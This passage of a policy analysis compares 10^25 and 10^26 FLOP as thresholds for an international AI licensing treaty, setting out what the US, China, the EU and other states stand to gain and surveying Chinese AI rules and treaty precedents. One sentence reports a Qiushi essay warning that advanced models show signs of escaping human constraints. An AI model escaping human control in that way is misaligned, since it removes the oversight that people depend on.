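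Without an agreed formula, states that want to move the threshold in opposite directions may well leave it alone, since it is the only number they have all accepted. An outdated threshold could last for years, as long as every party still preferred it to no treaty. For example, a state that would accept up to a tenfold fall in the compute needed to match a model trained at the original threshold would reach its limit in about two years if that compute fell threefold a year, and in one year if it fell tenfold.

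## Which states gain from each figure

A state negotiating over 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would want to know which of its own developers and their foreign rivals would need a licence, how much of its own law it would have to change, and what it would cost to check that everyone complied. The table gives rough answers. The columns on developers draw on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 and CSIS's count from May 2026. Both rely on Epoch's estimates where developers keep their compute secret, and both may miss some models. The other two columns are inferences.

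| State and threshold | Own developers needing a licence | Rivals needing a licence | Change to domestic law | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 10^25 | At least seven companies | Chinese companies and Mistral | New federal law, with a lower figure than the states use | High, with many sites to open |
| United States, 10^26 | OpenAI, xAI and probably others | None known | New federal law, at the states' figure | Lower, with fewer and larger sites |
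| China, 10^25 | Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei and probably Moonshot | All the leading American companies, and Mistral | New rules, with no existing figure | High, at home and in data centres rented abroad |
| China, 10^26 | None known | OpenAI, xAI and probably others | New rules, with no existing figure | Lower |
| EU, 10^25 | Mistral | American and Chinese companies | Add a licence to rules that already start here | Moderate, since the Commission already receives notices |
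| EU, 10^26 | None known | A few American companies | Add a licence above the existing tier | Low |
| France, 10^25 | Mistral | American and Chinese companies | EU law, which France can't change alone | A share of the EU's cost |
| France, 10^26 | None known | A few American companies | EU law, as above | A share of the EU's cost |
| South Korea, 10^25 | None known, but its next large models might | American and Chinese companies, and Mistral | New licensing law, with a lower figure than its decree | Moderate |
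| South Korea, 10^26 | None known | A few American companies | New licensing law, at the decree's figure | Low |
| No large developer, 10^25 | Almost none | No rivals, but most major foreign suppliers | New law with almost nobody to regulate | Low, unless foreign companies rent chips there |
| No large developer, 10^26 | None known | No rivals, but a few foreign suppliers | As above | Low |

Saudi Arabia is a possible exception, because the oil company Aramco trained a model there that Epoch AI estimates used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is rough, so the true figure could be above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

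The cost of verification is the hardest column to fill in, but the number of chips involved gives some idea. On Clark's assumptions about chip speed, a 90-day training run needs about 1,600 H100s for 10^25 FLOP and 16,000 for 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can usually find an undisguised data centre of about 10,000 chips. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates methods that a state can use alone from those that need the other side's cooperation. A treaty at 10^26 could rely more on the first kind, such as satellite images, while one at 10^25 would need more inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres.

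The United States would have to open the most buildings to inspectors, since it has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, according to The Next Web (2026). Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, points out in The Decoder that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. Inspectors would have to check those chips too, so a country with no AI developer of its own might still have to let inspectors into its data centres.

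### What followers gain from 10^26

Every Chinese and French model on Epoch AI's list falls between the two figures. The Chinese models range from Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, to Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25. The French ones are Mistral's two models, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. A treaty with a threshold of 10^25 would cover all of these models, and one with a threshold of 10^26 would cover none.

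Newer Chinese models may be in the same position. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in July 2026, reportedly uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on 16 trillion tokens but wouldn't reach 10^26 until 160 trillion. Meta used almost 16 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so K3 is probably above the EU's figure. It is probably still below the American one, unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of data or post-training.

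This exemption wouldn't last if followers expanded their training runs as fast as leaders have. A developer training at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP needs 2.8 times as much compute to reach 10^26, which takes about eight months at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch reports for frontier language models. But CSIS's May 2026 count included no Chinese model above 10^26. The count is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that Chinese developers have expanded their training runs more slowly.

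American limits on chip exports give Chinese developers a reason to train with less compute. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so focused on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). The think tank CNAS (2024) forecast that by 2027 developers limited to older chips could pay about ten times as much for the same training run. At Clark's prices, that would raise the cost of 10^26 FLOP from about $100 million to about $1 billion. The forecast assumed that export controls would be as effective as possible, which is doubtful given Patel's point about renting.

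CNAS also expected better algorithms to let restricted developers match once-leading models after only two or three years. The export controls therefore push Chinese companies to get more from each operation, and a threshold that counts operations would exempt those that succeed. For China, the main material attraction of 10^26 is that the American government would be licensing its own companies while Chinese companies with nearly equal models needed no permission.

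Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute thresholds is that they burden only the best-resourced developers. In a treaty, most of that burden would fall on the country with the richest companies.

This reverses the preferences in the earlier bargaining example, where State L, which had the leading developers, wanted a higher threshold than State F did. China and France have ambitious developers of their own, so they have more to lose from a low threshold than F did.

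### Why a leader might want 10^25

Some of the cost of a licence doesn't depend on the size of the run. If each application costs $3 million in staff, outside tests and legal advice, that adds 1.5% to 3% to the cost of a 10^26 run at $100 million to $200 million, but 15% to 30% to the cost of a 10^25 run at $10 million to $20 million. Only the leader pays under a 10^26 threshold. Lowering it to 10^25 would make the leader pay for more of its models, but its rivals would also pay, and the licence would raise the cost of their smaller runs by a larger percentage.

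The difference in AI resources between the United States and China is large. Epoch AI reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to The Next Web, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude Chinese state spending.

Some people suspect American companies of wanting rules for this reason. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), an article on K3, quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that the companies' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) unless they saw those models as a serious competitive threat. Krikorian can't observe their motives, and the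 companies say their reason is safety. Anthropic has asked for a domestic threshold of 10^25, and its *2028* (2026) says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. But that paper proposes to do this by controlling chips, not through licences. A domestic threshold wouldn't bind Chinese companies training in China, so the competitive argument for 10^25 only works if China joins.

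The United States might also gain from a threshold that covers its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a strict threshold would reduce the American lead by less than it seems to. The argument is weaker for a company like Moonshot if its recent gains came mainly from its own research.

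### How the treaty's duties change what states want

So far, being covered has meant needing a licence. If it only meant sending a notice, China might prefer the lower figure. Epoch's 2025 list has 16 American models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, against four Chinese ones. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore have told China about 16 American models in exchange for information about four of its own. The United States would have learned less than it revealed. (A government that dislikes disclosing anything at all might still refuse the exchange.)

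| What the treaty requires above the threshold | What a follower would probably prefer | What a leader would probably prefer |
|---|---|---|
| A notice | 10^25, to learn about more of the leader's models | 10^26, to reveal less |
| A licence that officials almost always grant | 10^26, to avoid the cost | 10^25, if the cost falls mainly on its rivals |
| A licence that officials often refuse | 10^26, and more strongly | 10^25 if it trusts the officials, otherwise 10^26 or higher |
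| An end to training | 10^26, which leaves room to catch up | A limit above its own largest runs |

The EU's existing rules show that a light duty can impose little burden on developers. According to the law firm Steptoe, developers must estimate a model's total compute before they start a large training run and notify the Commission if it will exceed 10^25 FLOP. They can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and they don't have to stop training while the Commission decides. If the Commission disagrees, they must assess and reduce the model's risks.

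A licence that officials can refuse is much more dangerous for a follower, whose best models use between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, than for a leader, whose biggest models exceed 10^26. All of the follower's best models need approval if the threshold is 10^25, and none do if it is 10^26, so under the lower figure one refusal could stop the most advanced project in the country. The leader needs approval for its biggest models under either figure. For the leader, the lower figure adds only its smaller models, and it also covers its rivals' models.

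Each state's preferred figure also depends on who approves training runs. If each government licenses its own developers, China has less to fear from 10^25, because it can approve any run it likes. If American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, as in MIRI's draft treaty, either government can use safety as an excuse to hold the other back. China would then have a strong reason to want a threshold high enough to exempt its models. The United States would have a similar reason to want its leading models exempt, and might ask for 10^27.

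A ban creates a different problem because it holds leaders at a fixed limit while followers catch up. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. A ban at 10^26 FLOP meets that condition better than a refusable licence at 10^25, because Chinese companies could still build models up to the limit while American companies with larger models had to wait. American negotiators would object to the ban for the same reason.

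Any early talks are more likely to cover lighter duties. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. If that cooperation began with notices, China could accept 10^25 with little disadvantage and later oppose it as the threshold for a licence.

### If leaders stay below 10^26

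Most of this assumes that the leader's best models are above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were below that figure, which makes the assumption doubtful. In March 2025, Anthropic had already told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 model, though it expected future models to be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

Suppose the leading country's best model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the follower's best takes 4 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers neither model, and one of 10^25 covers both. The follower would instead prefer a threshold of around 5 × 10^25, which covers only the leader's model. The leader has no equivalent option, because any threshold low enough to cover the follower's model also covers its own.

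In this case, 10^26 no longer burdens the leader. The American government could easily concede it, since its most efficient companies wouldn't have to apply for anything. Less efficient American companies would carry most of the burden. China would gain much less from 10^26 than if every leading American model were above it. If China cared more about restraining American companies than about protecting its own, it might now prefer 10^25, even as the threshold for a licence.

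States with no AI developers would have the clearest reason to change their minds. Neither threshold would impose costs on their companies, but a treaty set at 10^26 FLOP might give these states almost no protection from the most capable models.

### Governments and companies want different things

The European Commission and some of the largest EU member states disagree about the 10^25 threshold. France asked for an urgent review of it in a paper dated 20 January 2025, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers'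 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Mistral wants less regulation in general. It was among more than 45 companies whose leaders asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). It has also asked for simpler rules in a policy paper. Mistral did not propose a treaty threshold in either request, but both fit the interests of a company with models just above 10^25.

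If a treaty set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the EU's own rules would still apply to Mistral from 10^25, but France would have a good argument for raising the EU threshold. A treaty at 10^25 would make the EU threshold much harder to change. France therefore has an interest in the treaty's threshold beyond the cost of the licences.

The European Commission has an interest in the lower figure. European developers already face duties from 10^25 FLOP, and a treaty at that figure would impose similar duties on foreign companies that don't sell in Europe. American and British banks gained from the Basel accord in this way. The Commission also has much of the enforcement power it would need. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It would still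 need the power to refuse permission before training.

American companies don't agree with each other or with their government. Anthropic supports 10^25 in the United States, while David Sacks thinks that figure would hurt smaller developers. OpenAI publicly called for licences in 2023, according to CSIS. Google (2023) told EU legislators that compute thresholds were "unsuitable" and that the EU should regulate general-purpose AI through its high-risk uses. Those two positions are three years old and may have changed. A small American company with a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a large one that sells chips or cloud services to many such companies would presumably both want 10^26.

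The federal government is closer to wanting no figure at all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax" and that his administration opposes international regulation because it might hold back innovation. But in June 2026 the administration blocked non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. It seems more willing to limit what foreigners can do with American models than how American companies train them. It might favor a treaty threshold that mainly covered Chinese companies, but neither figure does.

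Some Americans who want to slow AI down don't want a training threshold. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Under such rules, a country's gains would depend on how its companies use their chips, and the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 would hardly matter.

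Less is known about disagreements inside China. Companies such as ByteDance and Huawei have more money for applications and reviews than Moonshot does, so they might object less to a threshold of 10^25. *Kimi and Xi*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, discusses three directions government policy could take: few restrictions, a Chinese version of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and full nationalisation. With few restrictions, China would want its companies exempt. If the state took over the leading laboratories, an outside licence would mean foreign officials reviewing a government project, which China would probably resist at either figure.

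Countries with no large developer have to weigh safety against price. A million output tokens cost $15 on K3, $4.40 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 on DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune. Licensing at 10^25 would hurt businesses that rely on the cheaper Chinese models if it delayed new ones or made them more expensive. Their governments might still accept delays or higher prices in return for oversight. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, according to Uuk. CSIS notes that the Global South has been absent from the making of the existing rules, which means many countries without a large developer have had no say in either figure.

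### What each side would probably propose first

These are guesses about talks on a licence that officials could refuse. A state's first offer may not be the figure it prefers, since a state that wanted 10^26 FLOP might open at 10^27 to leave room for concessions.

The EU would probably start by proposing 10^25, which its law already uses. The Commission is more interested in a treaty than most governments are. In September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels was considering a global deal after the American midterm elections. This is the safest of these guesses, but it would be wrong if the Commission raised its own threshold before the talks. France would almost certainly argue for a higher figure while the EU was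 deciding on its position.

South Korea would probably propose 10^26. It chose that number recently, and a lower one could apply to Korean companies as they expand. But it might follow the United States if the latter proposed a different figure.

The current American administration probably wouldn't propose a figure. A later one that wanted a treaty would be more likely to start at 10^26 or above than at 10^25, because the state laws use 10^26 and most American companies would find it easier to comply with. This is a low-confidence prediction, because Congress could adopt Anthropic's 10^25 first, and a government that mainly wanted to restrain Chinese developers would have a reason to propose 10^25 anyway.

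China's first offer is the hardest to predict. Its material interest would favour 10^26 or higher if developers needed a licence that could be refused, and 10^25 if they only had to give notice. The choice would also depend on how much compute its own best models use and how much it thinks the best American models use. Chinese officials can get the figures for Chinese models from their own companies, but for American models they have to rely on much the same rough estimates as everyone else. States with no large developer would lean towards 10^25 on safety grounds, though many would probably wait to see what the United States and China proposed.

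## Would China and other states without a figure accept one?

No Chinese law, regulation or technical standard is known to set a compute threshold, so China has no figure of its own to defend in treaty talks. At least two Chinese documents propose a threshold but leave the number blank. South Korea was in a similar position before it adopted the American figure of 10^26 FLOP. China could adopt it too, but its existing rules give it a reason to argue that compute is the wrong measure.

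### How Chinese rules classify AI

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the interim measures that seven government bodies issued in 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures exempt companies that only develop a model, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP triggers none of these duties until the developer offers the model to the public in China.

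The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI measures was very strict and applied from development through to the finished service, but the July text gave much more weight to innovation (川島, 2025, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*). A lawyer quoted in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026) points out that the measures are only departmental rules, which rank below a statute.

Later rules also depend on what a system does. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. A regulation on AI companions, covered in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, took effect in July 2026. China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* describes a draft technical standard that would sort AI applications into five security levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on each application's most serious risk.

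Chinese officials are comfortable with numerical limits when the numbers measure a model's output. In March 2024 the standards committee TC260 published security requirements for generative AI. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes these requirements and the national standard that followed. The March requirements call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. None of these numbers refers to training compute.

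The same committee came closer to a compute threshold in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from 2024, recommended registering systems whose computing power and reasoning ability reach "a certain threshold", but it didn't give a number. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* summarises that version as a map of risks across the whole life of a system. The second version, published in September 2025, added loss of control to the list of risks.

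Chinese legal scholars' draft AI law of March 2024 also gives no compute figure. The draft, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English, creates a category of "critical AI". This includes foundation models that pass "a certain level" of compute, size and use, which the draft doesn't specify. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its risks every year, prepare an emergency plan and set up a security department. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists the draft as not enacted.

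An older draft is closer to a licensing treaty, though it doesn't base the licence on compute. The *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), written by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and available in English from DigiChina, would require a permit to develop or provide any product on a "Negative List". Officials would draw up the list according to how important each kind of AI was to the economy and society, and how much harm it could do if attacked or misused. A decision on a permit could take about ten weeks, nearly as long as a 90-day training run.

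| Chinese rule or draft | Status | What triggers the main duties | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | In force | Offering a service to the Chinese public | None |
| Negative List model law, 2023 | Scholars' draft | Importance and potential harm | None known |
| Critical AI draft law, 2024 | Scholars' draft | Several tests, including a level of compute | Left blank |
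| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Guidance | Recommends registration above a threshold or in certain industries | Left blank |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | In force | AI-generated content | None |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | In force | Type of service | None known |
| Draft application security standard | Draft | One of five risk levels | None known |

### The law that China is still writing

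China still has no national AI statute. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The official also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and legislation on data, compute and algorithms. The announcement gave no threshold, and that legislation is supposed to secure the supply of compute rather than to limit how much a developer uses.

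A Chinese AI statute may take a while. 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in China's main legal newspaper, reports that the national legislature's 2026 plan lists AI only as a subject for research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allow. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor, says in the interview that China prefers to regulate one field at a time and write a general law once it has enough experience.

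The latest academic drafts of a Chinese AI law don't suggest that a strict licensing system is coming. Zhejiang University published one in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated rules and too many procedures to complete in advance. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, describes a proposal from Nanjing University for a short law of general principles. Regulators would fill in the details later, perhaps including a compute threshold.

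### What China and the United States have agreed

China's main international proposals deal more with who should make the rules than with where to set a threshold, and none is known to contain a compute figure. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports a governing institution within the UN framework, calls for testing based on risk levels, and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 China released an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

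Chinese officials and institutions have become more willing to discuss catastrophic risks. In 2025 China launched a network of institutions as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as evidence of that change. President Xi Jinping attended China's largest AI conference for the first time in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay isn't known to propose a figure for a training threshold.

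Xi's meetings with President Trump have produced small steps. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They had not agreed on a test for which systems the term covers.

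Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he wouldn't allow strong regulations that tried to control or suppress AI. The most specific result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

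Neither summit is known to have produced a compute figure. An incident channel doesn't need a threshold, because governments can discuss an accident regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The "minimum guardrails" might eventually need a threshold, but Trump's remarks suggest that the United States would be at least as hard to persuade as China to license training runs.

### Why China might accept a foreign number

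China wouldn't have to repeal any existing rule to accept a figure. If treaty talks overlapped with work on the new AI law, the law's drafters could write in the treaty's number where the scholars' draft says "a certain level". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* noted that Chinese policy circles were discussing compute thresholds, and the two documents that leave the figure unspecified support this, so Chinese negotiators wouldn't have to explain at home why compute should be measured.

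Because China has no figure yet, it could also set its own before the talks. Schelling and Putnam both argued that a domestic law can strengthen a negotiator's position. If China wrote 10^27 into a new statute, negotiators would have a third national figure to consider, and both 10^25 and 10^26 would look like less obvious choices than they do now. The lack of a Chinese figure therefore makes acceptance easier only until China adopts one.

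Compute is also a convenient unit for countries that don't trust each other. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that inspectors can measure compute and that large data centres are easier to detect than data or algorithms. It describes a system in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a very capable model, and compute providers would check for that notice before giving developers access. The brief suggests that this could develop into licensing, but it doesn't name a threshold.

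The EU's figure has a diplomatic advantage in Beijing because it isn't American. *人工智能立法* (徐 and 张, 2024), by two legal scholars in Chongqing, uses the EU's AI Act as a reference for Chinese legislation. *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (沈 and 陈徐, 2025), also by Chinese scholars, treats the domestic laws of Europe and America as a basis for international consensus, although it also calls for international law to reconcile their differences. Neither article argues for copying 10^25, but both suggest that Chinese lawyers don't reject European rules merely because they are European.

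China would find the European origin of 10^25 FLOP more acceptable than the American origin of 10^26, but the lower figure would restrict it more. Several Chinese models are above 10^25 and none is known to be above 10^26, so if the threshold triggered a licence that officials could refuse, China's material interests would favour 10^26. China could describe that figure as the South Korean standard, or as one that the US federal government has abandoned. Either description would make it easier to defend at home, and China's interest in the higher threshold is probably strong enough that it wouldn't reject 10^26 for its American origin.

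### Why China might refuse

China wants to help write international rules as well as follow them. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) presents the country's standards work as a contribution to the world. 徐 and 张 want China to have a greater say in global governance, and 沈 and 陈徐 argue that it should make its own proposals for international law and let its domestic rules spread abroad. A treaty presented as the worldwide extension of the AI Act would conflict with that ambition. But the standards work also shows that China is used to working inside international bodies, so including it in the drafting might meet much of this objection.

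Access to chips is a more serious problem. Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If the new rules work, they will close much of the route Dylan Patel described.

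A compute threshold would regulate an input that the United States is already trying to deny China, so Chinese officials could easily see the two policies as one, even though a threshold doesn't reduce anybody's supply of chips. The UN advisers list governments' ability to restrict access to compute as an advantage for enforcement, but acknowledge that export controls make it contested. They also suggest that only certified developers from participating countries should have access to large amounts of compute, which Chinese officials might see as the existing export controls under a UN name.

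American officials have given China reasons to suspect that safety rules are meant to hold it back. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A threshold that mostly burdened American developers would be some evidence of good faith. Salib and Goldstein's condition that the deal not leave China permanently in second place would still apply to whatever happened above the threshold.

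China can respond to a shortage of chips by making its own or by getting more from the ones it has. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is adapting its hardware and models to limited compute. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. If China succeeded in making its own chips, the complaint about access would be weaker, but compliance would be harder to check because foreign suppliers would no longer know how many chips China had.

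China's preference for the UN matters more for where a threshold is negotiated than for which number is chosen. China could reject 10^26 in a G7 agreement and accept the same figure in a UN text that developing countries had helped to write. A UN agreement would be harder to reach, however, because many more governments would have to consent, and the United States opposes international regulation even in smaller groups.

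### China's record with other countries' numbers

Two earlier cases suggest that China cares more about what it would cost to comply with a numerical limit than about who wrote it. The first is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries could delay the cuts for ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. China easily qualified, but it didn't join at first because rich countries had used these chemicals freely and hadn't promised to pay for the replacements.

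In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991, accepting a timetable and a threshold that other governments had written, after they agreed to share the cost. It stopped nearly all production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals in 2007, two and a half years before its deadline.

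For AI, the equivalent of that fund might be access to chips or a later start for licensing. Both would be worth more to China than money and harder for the United States to give. A delay is also worth far more in AI than it was in refrigeration. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold during a two-year grace period. American negotiators would therefore be unlikely to offer anything close to ten years.

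Bank capital is the second case. China, unlike Japan, had no part in negotiating the Basel Committee's original accord, and it didn't join the committee until 2009. It still wrote the accord's 8% minimum capital ratio into its commercial banking law in 1995, because it was modernising its banks and wanted foreigners to take them seriously.

China put the number into law long before most of its banks could meet it. The regulator counted only eight that did at the end of 2003. The government put $45 billion into two of the largest banks that year, and new rules in 2004 gave the industry until 2007 to comply. China was willing to adopt a foreign standard and, for about a decade, to tolerate widespread failure to meet it. A similar delay in compliance would ruin a licensing treaty, because one unlicensed training run could produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

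*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail in particular countries, argues that China has no tradition of independent regulators who can enforce a compute threshold against powerful officials and the companies they support. The ozone agreement offers some support for this worry. After 2012, global emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose unexpectedly, and scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery, and stronger enforcement in China probably helped. Foreign scientists could detect the violation because the gas drifted across borders, but a training run releases nothing comparable.

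China has also refused numerical limits outright. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted it to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level, which he didn't expect. China had far fewer weapons and saw no reason to let the countries with the largest arsenals define the limits.

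A compute treaty could resemble any of these cases, depending on what it required. A duty to notify would be about as light a burden as a reporting standard, and China might adopt it to help its companies' reputation abroad, as it did with the bank ratio. A licence that foreign officials could refuse would be much more like nuclear arms control. The ozone case is the most hopeful precedent for a requirement between these two, but only if the richer side pays.

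### What China might offer instead

China could propose a test of what models can do, which would suit its regulators because they already require tests before a public launch. According to Compliance Week, Beijing has controlled the release of models through its filing system since 2023 and could extend that system to more dangerous models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a World Internet Conference report that proposes shared safety tests, cross-border warnings, and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and stopping the deployment of models. The conference is close to China's internet regulator, so the report may indicate what officials would accept.

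A capability test addresses the danger more directly than a count of operations, and it wouldn't penalise a country for lacking chips. But testers have no standard method, and proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is very difficult, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. The tests also can't be run until the model exists, so China's proposal would turn a licence to train into a licence to release. It would do nothing about a model that a laboratory kept for its own use or that somebody stole before the tests.

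A treaty could use training compute to determine which developers must give notice, and capability tests to determine which models they may release. China might accept 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for notice, since Chinese companies could still train models above it.

China might also propose a different number, or combine compute with other criteria, as the scholars' draft does. The wording would matter as much as the figure. Suppose China proposed covering models with more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute and at least 100 million users. A laboratory that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research would need no licence. If either condition were enough, the treaty would cover that laboratory, but also a chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP that had 100 million users. The draft's phrase "compute, parameters, and scale of use" leaves some doubt about whether a model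 must meet every condition.

A third option is to let a joint technical body choose the threshold. This would address the complaint that the number was set abroad, and the body could revise it as methods improved. The AI dialogue between the two governments could be a starting point, and China's safety network could take part. The UN advisers suggest running sensitive tests in neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

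However, neither country is ready to staff such a body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* says that no single US agency is responsible for testing models, deciding on their release and negotiating with China. It describes a similar problem in China, where many ministries and security agencies share responsibility for AI. At the UN, the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 can assess evidence, but its mandate doesn't let it prescribe policy.

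The parties would also need a temporary threshold while the experts deliberated. They would probably pick 10^25 or 10^26, because a temporary number hardly seems worth a long argument. The 10^26 in Biden's executive order was also a placeholder, and American states were still copying it after the order was revoked. If any change required both governments' consent, as in MIRI's draft, either could keep the temporary number in force.

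### Britain, Japan and India

Britain, Japan and India aren't known to have adopted a compute threshold. In 2023 the British government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced then available, a definition that changes as models improve and needs no number. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but no law with a compute figure is known to have followed. Britain has no large national developer above 10^25 FLOP and has an institute that already tests foreign models, so it could probably accept either threshold and would care more about whether its inspectors had access.

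In 2023, Japan led the G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code contains no compute threshold. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on cooperation with companies and has no fines. Japan might follow the United States or South Korea in adopting 10^26 FLOP, though it showed in the Basel talks on bank capital that it could demand a concession before accepting a ratio proposed by others.

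India published AI guidelines in November 2025 that favoured existing laws over a new AI statute. It may be the hardest of the three to persuade, because it has often rejected rules that favour early movers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a weapon before 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. A compute threshold would formally apply to every country equally, and 10^26 would barely affect Indian developers at first. But if American and Chinese companies had already built their largest models without a licence, and Indian companies needed one to catch up, India could call either threshold discriminatory too.
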